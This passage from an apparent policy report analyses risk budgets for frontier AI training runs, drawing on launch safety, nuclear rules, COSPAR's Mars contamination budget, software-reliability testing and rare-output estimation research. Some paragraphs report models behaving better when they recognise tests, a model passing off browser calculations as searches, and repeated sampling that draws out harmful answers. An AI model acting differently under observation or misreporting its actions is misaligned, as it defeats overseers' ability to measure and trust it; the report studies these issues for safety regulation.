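A single run is also a poor guide to how much computing a company uses. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so $10 billion would pay for about 70 of them. Much of the money presumably goes on serving customers, and some goes on experiments and on generating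 training data. The experiments and data can make the next model more capable without adding to its official training total.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more computation, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But it doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 on Anthropic's index while o3 scored 149. A loss limit set between those two values would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

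Developers could also make their loss look worse without making their models less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider a limit on loss worthwhile but not as good as other ways to slow AI development. Loss might still serve as a checkpoint within a training plan. If pretraining produced a much better network than the plan had forecast, the developer would have to re-estimate the risk before continuing.

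### Models, releases and companies

A regulator could instead make each model the unit. This suits testing, because evaluators need a particular set of weights, and METR still publishes reports on individual models. However, some of the most capable models never reach the public in the form that the company uses. Anthropic's December figures included three unreleased models, the latest of which scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. A per-model rule would have to cover unreleased models, and the risk of theft has already begun by the time there is a model to assess.

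A release decision is easier to identify because it has a date and someone has to approve it. It is a sensible place for a second check, but it comes after any harm from training and internal use, and it would never come for a model that the company kept to itself.

METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed each of four companies as a whole over a fixed period, from 16 February to 16 March. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information on how they used and monitored them. This approach avoids the problem of counting runs, and it covers agents built on different models and research in which one model helps to build another. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to combine such assessments into one for the whole industry.

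A company-wide assessment is probably the best way to find out how much risk a developer creates, but it doesn't by itself give a regulator an obvious moment to refuse permission. It is also slightly out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic's August risk report had a coverage date of 15 July, and a company may finish training a new model between the coverage date and publication. A regulator could use company assessments to track total risk and still require permission for each training plan.

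The main advantage of a per-run limit is that it applies before the model exists. SB 53 shows that a law can be written this way. Its definition of a frontier developer, quoted on the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act* page, includes anyone who has started training a model and "intends to use" enough computation to exceed the threshold. A per-run limit would go slightly further by requiring a decision before training starts. The regulator would have to decide when it knows least about the model, but a refusal would leave no weights to steal and no half-finished product to defend. Companies can already treat the start of pretraining as a safety decision. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and weight security.

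## Dividing a total risk among many runs

Once a regulator has decided what counts as a run, it needs to know how many runs to expect. A risk that seems negligible for one run may be serious when hundreds of runs each carry it.

Let p be the probability that one run leads to a catastrophe, which in the running example means an incident with more than 50 deaths. If N runs are independent, the probability that none leads to a catastrophe is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With two runs, this is 2p − p². Subtracting p² avoids counting twice the case in which both runs lead to a catastrophe, and this correction is tiny when p is small. For N runs, the total is close to Np as long as Np is well below 1.

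For the illustrative 200 runs over ten years, each with a risk of 5 in a million, the exact formula gives a total risk of 0.09995%, so the simple sum of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) is accurate enough. Addition is badly wrong for high risks. Twenty runs with a 10% risk each have a total risk of 88%, but adding the risks gives an impossible 200%.

If developers carry out 2,000 runs instead of 200 and the per-run limit stays at 5 in a million, the total risk rises to about 1 in 100. Keeping the total at 1 in 1,000 would mean cutting the per-run limit to 5 in 10 million. A regulator can't fix both the per-run limit and the total unless it also caps the number of runs.

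### Industries that let the total grow

Most regulators of dangerous industries set a limit for each activity and let the total risk grow with the number of activities. The American launch rule, in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, sets its limits for "any launch". An older version of a related rule, in LegalFix's *Section 417.107*, allows 0.0001 expected casualties per launch, and the rules do not appear to cap the annual total. At that limit, 100 launches a year would cause one casualty a century on average, and 1,000 launches a year would cause one a decade. In 2016 the FAA, the federal aviation regulator, also gave launch and re-entry separate risk budgets, so a vehicle that launches and returns can use both.

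A yearly total can still influence the per-launch limit. In a 2014 presentation, the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety proposed that the yearly risk to people on the ground be a third of the risk from ordinary aviation. To achieve this under the conditions of the time, it recommended a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties per mission. If the number of missions grew tenfold, the yearly risk could grow tenfold without any mission breaking the limit.

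Similarly, in nuclear power, the NRC's core-damage benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year applies to each reactor. If every reactor were exactly at that level, a fleet of 100 would have one core-damage accident every 100 years on average, and a fleet of 400 would have one every 25 years.

Britain's limit for large chemical accidents applies to each site separately. O'Donnell reports that about 50 of the country's major hazard sites exceeded HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident affecting 50 or more people. If the estimates were right, those sites together would have such an accident more than once a century on average. HSE's planning advice in 2009 also assessed each case separately. When a developer wanted to build houses near a hazardous site, HSE considered how many people would live in them, but not how many already lived nearby. A series of housing estates, each acceptable on its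 own, could therefore put a large population at risk.

In AI, Ziosi and colleagues warn, the total could rise unnoticed if developers rely on marginal risk.

### The contamination budget for Mars

Planetary protection, the effort to stop spacecraft from carrying life between planets, is the closest precedent for a shared risk budget. Microbes from one country's spacecraft might spread on Mars and ruin the search for native life for everyone, so the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, considered all missions together. NASA's history *When Biospheres Collide* (2015) reports that in 1966 a COSPAR subcommittee recommended limiting the total probability of contaminating a planet of biological interest to 1 in 1,000 over the whole period of exploring it for life. Tennen's *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (2002) reports that COSPAR adopted this objective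 in 1969 and set the period to end in 1988.

COSPAR gave the United States and the Soviet Union 440 in a million each and left 120 in a million for all other countries together. NASA's planetary quarantine officer then divided the American share among missions according to their type and how many similar ones NASA expected to fly. In *Planetary Quarantine*, Hall lists allocations of 45 in a million for Mariner 4, which flew past Mars, and 100 in a million for each of the two Viking missions, which included landers. A contractor kept a running record of the probability that earlier missions had contaminated their targets.

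The Viking missions were initially allotted a risk of only 72 in a million each. NASA raised their shares because earlier Mariner missions to Mars had succeeded. This was reasonable up to a point, since a probe that has safely flown past Mars no longer poses a risk to it. But if an AI regulator gave one run the whole budget of 1 in 1,000 and reused it for the next each time a run proved safe, the total risk of 200 runs, measured before the first, would be 18%.

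Engineers checked whether a mission was within its share using a model by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. The model's simplest form gives the probability of contamination as m × Pg, where m is the average number of live organisms the spacecraft releases and Pg is the probability that a given organism multiplies and contaminates the planet. Engineers could estimate m by counting the microbes on the spacecraft and multiplying by the chances that a microbe would survive sterilisation, the journey and the landing, and then escape.

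Estimating Pg was much harder. According to Hall, the US Space Science Board recommended 1 in 10,000 for Mars in 1970. A Viking mission with an allocation of 1 in 10,000 could therefore release an average of one live organism. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) reports that by 1978, after Viking had studied the planet, the recommended value for most of the surface was below 1 in 10 billion. That would have let the same mission release a million organisms. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of Pg varied by up to ten orders of magnitude.

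The number of missions was also uncertain. Sagan and Coleman assumed 60 landers and 30 flybys or orbiters. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968), in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy*, confirm that the COSPAR standard rested on the idea that settling the question of life might take as many as 60 missions. By 1981, however, only two American craft, the Viking landers, had landed on Mars, and NASA didn't plan to explore the planet further until the 1990s. Dividing the total risk by the forecast number of missions had therefore given each mission a smaller share than necessary. A forecast of AI training runs could easily be too low, because cheaper computing would let more developers carry out more runs.

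### Why COSPAR gave up the numbers

*A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981), written mostly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued for dropping the scheme. Each new project was negotiating its own parameters, and many would need waivers. The Space Science Board's biology committee had condemned the probabilities, especially Pg, as numbers for "phenomena that are qualitatively unknown". For the outer planets, the board had proposed a value below 1 in 100 trillion only so that NASA could show on paper that missions met their allocations.

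Barengoltz and colleagues proposed sorting missions into five categories by target and type. A flyby of a planet with little biological interest would need only some paperwork, while a Mars lander would need clean assembly and perhaps partial sterilisation. COSPAR adopted categories in 1984 and, as Tennen explains, eliminated the overall probability limit. Some missions still had to calculate their contamination risk, but they no longer shared a total risk limit.

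AI companies' capability thresholds resemble these categories because both attach precautions to something observable rather than to a probability. The National Research Council notes that the probability still plays some role. If a policy still aims to keep contamination below some level, choosing how thoroughly to sterilise a lander implies a view about Pg, even if nobody writes it down.

I don't think this history shows that a risk budget is unworkable. Dividing a 1 in 1,000 risk of contaminating Mars among countries and missions was easy. NASA struggled to determine whether a mission met its share, because one number in the calculation was close to a guess. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, and resolving it would be more urgent because an AI accident, unlike contaminating Mars, could kill people.

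### When runs share a flaw

The Sagan-Coleman model treats each microbe as an independent trial. Harrison and North (1973), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Planetary Contamination Models*, objected that all the microbes face the same planet. If Mars is too hostile for any of them, a million microbes pose no more risk than one. In one of their examples, an expert puts the probability that a single microbe will contaminate Mars at 1 in 10,000, but the probability that Mars can be contaminated at all at 1 in 100. As the number of microbes grows, the total risk rises towards 1 in 100 but never exceeds it. Multiplying the single-microbe probability by the number of microbes would give 1 in 100 for 100 microbes and a higher risk for any larger number.

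AI runs can depend on each other in the same way. Several developers might use the same method to train their models to behave safely, and that method might have an unnoticed flaw. When one fault defeats several safeguards or several runs at once, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the method is flawed, and a flawed method gives each run a 10% chance of catastrophe. Each run then carries a risk of 0.1%. If the method is flawed, the chance that at least one of 20 runs causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Multiplying by the 1% chance of a flaw gives a total risk of about 0.88%. Treating the runs as independent, each with a 0.1% risk, gives about 1.98%.

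| Number of runs | Total risk if runs are independent | Total risk with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 1.98% | 0.88% |
| 50 | 4.88% | 0.99% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 1.00% |

However many runs there are, the total risk can't exceed the 1% chance that the method is flawed. More generally, adding the risks of individual runs never understates the total if each estimate is right. A regulator that divides its risk budget by the number of runs is therefore cautious if the runs share a flaw.

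The per-run limit may even be too cautious. If the chance of a flaw were 0.1% instead of 1%, each run would have a risk of 100 in a million. That is 20 times the illustrative limit, so the regulator would refuse every run, even though the total risk could never exceed the illustrative budget of 1 in 1,000, even with thousands of runs.

However, the shared flaw makes it more likely that more than one catastrophe happens. With 20 runs, the average number of catastrophes is 0.02 whether the runs share the flaw or are independent, but the chance of two or more is 0.61% with the shared flaw and 0.02% if the runs are independent. This difference matters for incidents that kill 50 people each, but not for extinction, which can happen only once. The chance of a second incident may be lower in practice, because developers might find and fix the flaw after the first.

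More seriously, developers may leave the possible shared flaw out of their estimates. A developer that assumes the method is sound might estimate its risk at 4 in a million and pass, even though the possible flaw adds 1,000 in a million. To keep that addition below 5 in a million, the developer would need to be confident that the chance of a flaw was less than 1 in 20,000. Because every run depends on the same method, one thorough check of it could reduce the total risk more than 200 separate reviews of individual runs would.

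### What safe runs teach

Harrison and North use a thumbtack to show how much people can learn from repeated trials. Three people each think there is a 50% chance that a tack will land on the side called heads. The first has tossed this tack for months and knows that it lands on each side equally often. The second knows that it always lands the same way, but not which way. The third considers every long-run proportion of heads equally likely. They put the probability of ten heads in ten tosses at about 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2 and 1 in 11, respectively. If the tack lands on heads ten times, the first person still thinks the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. The second is now certain of heads, and the third puts the chance at 11 in 12.

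The outcomes of runs that share a possible flaw are also evidence about whether the flaw exists. A flawed method would have a 12% chance of getting through 20 runs without a catastrophe. If all 20 are safe, the probability of a flaw falls from 1% to 0.12%, and the risk from the next run falls from 1,000 in a million to about 120 in a million.

It would take 51 safe runs to bring the next run's risk below 5 in a million. But before the first of them begins, those 51 runs carry a total risk of almost 1%, ten times the illustrative budget for the decade. A regulator therefore can't rely on safe runs to prove the method is safe enough, because the risk of collecting that evidence would exceed the limit.

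Safe runs are also weaker evidence against a flaw if the flaw rarely causes harm. If a flawed method gave each run only a 1% chance of catastrophe, 20 safe runs would lower the probability of a flaw only from 1% to 0.82%. A run that has caused no harm yet may still be unsafe, because thieves may already have the weights or the model may not have had a chance to do serious harm.

A record of safe runs is even weaker evidence when models are becoming more capable, because a safety method might work on models that can't deceive their testers but fail on models that can. Suppose half of the original 1% is the chance of a flaw that appears only above a level of ability that no model has reached. The first 20 runs don't test for that flaw, so its probability stays at about 0.5%. If the 21st model is the first to reach that level, its risk is about 560 in a million, instead of the 120 in a million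 that the safe record seemed to support.

### Ways to share the budget

Equal shares are the easiest to administer. Each of the 200 expected runs gets 5 in a million, and no company can complain that another got more. But if 150 of the runs need only 1 in a million each, equal shares leave 600 in a million unused while the regulator refuses more capable models that need 8 in a million. Equal shares also give companies a reason to split their work into more runs. O'Donnell mentions a similar problem in chemical safety, where some ways of scoring risk can produce inconsistent decisions if operators resort to "salami slicing".

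A regulator could set shares by expected capability instead. Giving the 150 less capable runs 1 in a million each would leave 850 in a million for the other 50, or 17 in a million each. The total would be the same, and more of the useful runs could go ahead. However, a company would have to forecast its model's abilities before training it, and would get a larger allowance by predicting a more dangerous model.

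Hall reports that NASA's allocation method generally favoured orbiters and flybys over landers, because orbiters and flybys could often meet their allocations with reliable guidance and avoid expensive decontamination. An AI regulator could also take cost into account by giving a smaller share of the total risk to runs whose developers can reduce it cheaply, leaving more for the other runs.

If the regulator allocated the budget first come, first served, it would not need to forecast the number of runs. But five early runs at 200 in a million each would use up the decade's budget. Developers would have a reason to start before they were ready, and the budget would go to runs that could have been safer a few years later, when safety methods had improved.

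An auction would put a price on risk. If each one-in-a-million unit of risk sold for an invented price of $10 million, the whole budget would cost $10 billion. A developer that could cut its risk from 5 in a million to 3 in a million for less than $20 million would do so instead of buying the larger share. The cheapest reductions would therefore happen first, and the regulator wouldn't need to know each company's costs. But a developer could save the same $20 million by understating its risk by 2 in a million. Rich companies could also buy shares to keep rivals out. The money would go to the government holding the auction, though many of the people at risk would live elsewhere.

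I favour setting shares by type of run and holding back some of the budget for unexpected applicants. This resembles what NASA did, and the regulator can revise the shares when the forecast proves wrong. An auction makes sense only once outsiders can check risk estimates well enough that companies gain little by understating them.

### Who holds the total

If several countries train frontier models, they must agree on a total risk for their national limits to work as a global limit. COSPAR's split, applied to the illustrative budget, would give two leading countries 88 runs each and all other countries 24 in total. Countries that expected to catch up would probably object.

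COSPAR could only recommend shares of the total risk because its quarantine requirements were, as Tennen explains, scientific self-regulation without the force of law. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which COSPAR (2021) cites as the basis of its policy, requires countries to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds but does not specify a maximum probability.

American scientists soon suspected that Soviet missions had used far more than their share of the total risk. The Soviet Union lost contact with its Venus 3 probe before the probe's carrier craft could steer away from the planet. According to NASA, American scientists believed that the unsterilised carrier hit Venus in March 1966. Another probe, Zond 2, may have hit Mars. If Soviet craft had carried live microbes to Mars, they would have released considerably more there than COSPAR expected from all robotic missions together. Outsiders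 could neither confirm this nor rule it out, because the Soviet programme didn't disclose how it sterilised its craft.

Murray, Davies and Eckman (1967), in *Planetary Contamination II*, argued that American restraint could not reduce the risk below the level Soviet missions had already created. They proposed limiting the total American contribution to a fixed fraction of the Soviet one. Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg replied to this and another paper in *Contamination of Mars*, and read both as calling for an end to the COSPAR standards.

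The proposal by Murray and colleagues has the same weakness as counting only marginal risk, because it lets a country do more harm whenever its rival does. If two countries each allowed themselves as much risk as the other, neither would have a limit. Murray and colleagues' argument is also weaker for AI than for Mars. Once microbes from Earth have spread across a planet, a few more make little difference, but a second AI incident can kill another 50 people. If one country used a risk of 3,000 in a million, the others would still add 560 in a million by using their full shares under the COSPAR split, which they could still avoid.

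A risk budget is credible only if exhausting it has consequences. If developers used up the decade's 1 in 1,000 in four years, a regulator that kept to the total would have to refuse every run for the next six. Governments would be under great pressure to increase the budget, especially if other countries were still training. Releasing the budget in yearly instalments of 100 in a million would shorten any halt to less than a year. Restarting the ten-year period with every run would avoid halts but remove the limit on total risk. Planetary protection has moved in this direction. According to the National Research Council, its time limits now restart with each mission.

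The budget could also run out because of new information about old runs. Suppose a regulator has approved 100 runs at 5 in a million each, leaving half the budget. It then discovers that ten of the resulting models carry a risk of 40 in a million each because of poor security at one company. The risk used rises from 500 to 850 in a million, and the next 100 runs have to share the remaining 150, or 1.5 in a million each.

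## What tests can show about very rare failures

However a regulator divides the total risk, each developer has to show that its run stays within its share. The most direct way to measure how often something fails is to try it many times and count the failures. Showing that the probability of failure is very small this way takes an enormous number of trials, even if none of them fail.

### The rule of three

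Suppose trials are independent and each has the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so a test with no failures puts a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the rate. Lowering that bound to the illustrative limit of 5 in a million takes about 600,000 trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 950,000 trials in total.

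If each trial is a whole training run, 100 safe runs show only that the risk is below about 3% per run, which is 6,000 times the illustrative limit of 5 in a million. Showing that the risk is below that limit would take about 600,000 safe runs, or 30,000 years at 20 runs a year. The risk may be far below 3%, but 100 safe runs don't show how far, because they would be likely whether the risk was 5 in a million or 1 in 1,000.

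Failures are much more informative than successes. If the true failure rate were 5 in a million, the chance of any failure in 1,000 trials would be only 0.5%, so even one would be strong evidence that the rate was higher. It is therefore far easier to show by testing that something is too dangerous than that it is safe enough.

A developer could use a much smaller trial, such as one message to a finished model, and run 600,000 of those, but the bound would then apply only to the risk from one message. Suppose a model will answer a trillion messages in its lifetime and any failure could cause a catastrophe. To keep the total risk within 5 in a million, the failure rate must be below 5 in a billion billion per message. Demonstrating that rate would take 600,000 times as many test messages as the model will ever answer. If only one failure in a million led to a catastrophe, the developer would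 still need 600 billion test messages.

### What software engineers found

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over critical controls in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a program allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They assumed that every input is equally likely to cause a failure, which is the easiest case to test. A program at that limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would have to run a single copy for about 1.14 million years to expect one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would need about 114 years.

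Fixing faults along the way doesn't shorten the testing enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. AI developers who train away each harmful behaviour they discover may face similar diminishing returns.

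Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, a given pair should fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failures were once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. When researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. An AI developer also assumes independence if it multiplies the failure rate of a model's safety training by the failure rate of a filter on its outputs.

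Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that testers can run quickly. The table shows the expected test time for the same one-in-a-billion requirement if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
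| 1 a month | 16 days |

A model that advised on one decision a month might benefit from this exception, but a chatbot with millions of users would not. The tester also has to check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe. If a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. Testers would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before the chance of a billion more reached 50%.

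They also considered a development method that has worked on every project so far. After n successes, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), the same rule that gave 11 in 12 for the thumbtack that had landed on heads ten times. If this rule applied to training runs, the risk from the next run after 100 safe ones would be about 1%, and reaching 5 in a million would take about 200,000 safe runs. Someone who starts confident that the method works can reach a low estimate after far fewer runs, but most of the assurance then comes from that initial belief, which needs its own justification.

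Ultra-reliable software could exist, but testers can't confirm in advance that a program is that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend simple designs, small changes to proven products, and separate safety systems, so that lives do not depend on one program being almost perfect. Under British nuclear guidelines, which followed this approach, no one could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

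Aviation regulators set a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, but the guidance on aircraft software that Littlewood and Strigini quote set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could estimate them with enough confidence. It relied on good development practice instead, so the limit is less of a precedent for AI than it appears. Butler and Finelli thought engineers had to choose between a weaker requirement and giving up on measuring reliability by experiment, and found neither option appealing.

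In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that their basic message still held, although cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence in such tests depends more on whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also denied having proposed a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000, on how low a failure probability anyone can demonstrate. The limit, they wrote, depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system at Sizewell B had needed a failure probability of 1 in 10 million per demand, and a newer British reactor design required 1 in a billion.

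### Estimating rare outputs with fewer trials

AI researchers can read a model's internal calculations or deliberately make it less safe, which aircraft engineers couldn't do with a flight computer. Several recent methods use abilities like these to estimate how likely rare outputs are without waiting for them to occur.

One of these methods is importance sampling, which tests the model mostly where failures are likely and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose one real prompt in a million uses an obscure format, and the model fails on a tenth of those prompts. Random testing would need about 10 million prompts to find one failure. A tester who suspects the format could use it in half of 1,000 test prompts and see about 50 failures, a rate of 5%. The format is 500,000 times as common in the test as in real use, so the tester divides 5% by 500,000 and gets the true failure rate of 1 in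 10 million. But a tester who never thinks of the format would probably see no failures and estimate the risk at zero.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared this method with activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the failure. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal values on random prompts and estimates how often they would reach the levels that produce the rare output. The best version split each recording into two parts and combined parts from different prompts, producing about 4.3 billion artificial recordings from 65,536 real ones.

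Wu and Hilton used tiny models with one, two or four layers, and tried to estimate how often each model would choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They found the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, 65,536 times as many as each method could use. They scored an estimate q of a true probability p as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores zero, a tenfold overestimate about 1.4 and a tenfold underestimate about 6.7, so underestimates, which give false reassurance, score worse. Importance sampling did best, and both methods beat random sampling.

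These results are encouraging, but they concern single tokens, which a developer could simply block. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the behaviours people fear involve long outputs or actions in the outside world. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest outputs, while activation extrapolation tended to overestimate their probabilities. Parulekar and Liu's own method often had less bias, but it too has been tried only on small models.

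Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole answers from larger models. They changed each model's internal values to make harmful answers more common, then corrected their estimates for the change. This let them estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, although 500 ordinary answers would usually include no harmful ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple counting, a useful reduction but far too small to make probabilities near one in a billion measurable.

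Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measured the probability of a harmful answer for each of many prompts, then tracked how the highest probability grew as they added prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

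The team tested this on Claude models with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across a wider range of sample sizes, the average error in forecasting the worst prompt was a factor of about 50, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250, and 72% of its forecasts were too low.

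Jones and colleagues extrapolated over a factor of 1,000 at most. They expect the method to work at larger scales, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating over a factor of a million. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of the severity of language models' errors, warns that its fitted curves summarise the shape of the data but are "not a calibrated extrapolator".

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a much longer one, six steps of this kind reach a probability of 1 in a million. They tested this on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 test prompts. However, they looked for overlong answers,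 which waste computing power, rather than behaviour that could kill people. They also generated the prompts artificially, and caution that the resulting probabilities do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### From a rare output to a catastrophe

A good estimate of how often a model produces harmful outputs is not an estimate of how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe. One reason is that people may use the model differently from the testers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to reduce this problem by replaying real conversations that people had with an older model and having the new model write the next reply. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and its estimates of how often models misbehaved were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

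The rarest behaviour the method can be expected to measure occurs once in 200,000 messages. That is 5 in a million, the same figure as the illustrative limit, but per message instead of per training run. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour that rare would happen 5,000 times a day. Old conversations may also be a poor guide to new ones, because people find new uses for a more capable model.

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, the model labelled traditional tests as tests almost 100% of the time. It gave the same label to 5.1% of tests that replayed real conversations and 5.4% of the real conversations themselves, so replaying conversations largely stops the model from recognising tests. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to do serious damage, and a test that did might look suspicious.

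The rule of three can set the upper bound too low for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Suppose a model passes all 600,000 tests but recognises 99% of them. Only the other 6,000 provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it, so the upper bound is 500 failures in a million instead of 5. If it recognises every test, no number of passes shows how it would behave in real use.

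Attackers can also turn a rare output into a likely one by trying repeatedly. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% drew at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing within 10,000 attempts. Rewording a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Someone who stole the weights could remove the safety training altogether, and tests of how often the original model refused would then be irrelevant.

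Most harmful answers do not lead to any harm. Suppose 1,000 people get dangerous instructions from a model over its lifetime. If each has a 1 in a billion chance of using them to kill more than 50 people, the total risk is 1 in a million, which is within the illustrative limit. If each has a 1 in a million chance, the total is 1 in 1,000, which is 200 times the limit. Tests of the model would give the same result in both cases, because the cases differ only in how likely people are to act on the instructions. That likelihood has to be estimated through probabilistic risk assessment and expert forecasts.

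### Forecasting a model before training

When a limit applies before training, there is no model to test, so the developer has to use earlier models or smaller training runs to predict what the model will be like.

The simplest forecast is that the new model will behave like the last one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI's method, compares this forecast with one made by replaying conversations. For GPT-5.4, replaying was more accurate for only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and no better on average. Many of the rates had hardly changed since GPT-5.2, so assuming no change worked well. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

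A developer can therefore make reasonable forecasts from an old model if the new one is similar, but the dangerous runs may be those that produce a model unlike the old one. GPT-5.1, for example, misbehaved in a new way by using a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replaying conversations would have revealed this before release, but only once GPT-5.1 existed. A forecast based only on the previous model's known faults would have missed it.

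Forecasting a model's abilities is also difficult. Developers can use smaller runs to predict pretraining loss, but a model with a better loss can still be less capable. GPT-4.5, for example, had a better loss than o3 but was less capable. Even a correct forecast of an overall score would not show whether the model had improved at writing poetry or at designing viruses.

Forecast errors matter even when most forecasts are good. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the same calculator trick. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and real use, which better engineering might fix. But they had access to the finished model when they made the forecast, and it was one of 20 predictions.

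Suppose 19 out of 20 of a developer's risk estimates are right and the other is too low by a factor of 21. An estimate of 3 in a million then means an average risk of 6 in a million, which is over the illustrative limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to aim for an estimate of 2.5 in a million. Forecasts made before training could easily be worse. If one in 20 were too low by a factor of 1,000, the developer would have to aim for about 1 in 10 million.

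## Estimating risk with models and expert forecasts

Tests can't show that a catastrophe has only a few chances in a million of happening, so engineers in dangerous industries calculate such odds using probabilistic risk assessment. This method breaks a rare accident into more common events, estimates how likely each one is, and combines the results. For a nuclear plant, for example, engineers start from the failure rates of pumps and valves.

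### A small fault tree

A fault tree starts with the accident and traces it back to its possible causes. Jackson and colleagues describe how logic gates connect the causes. An AND gate means every event below it must happen, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. An OR gate means any one is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities and subtracts their small overlap. Both rules assume the events are independent.

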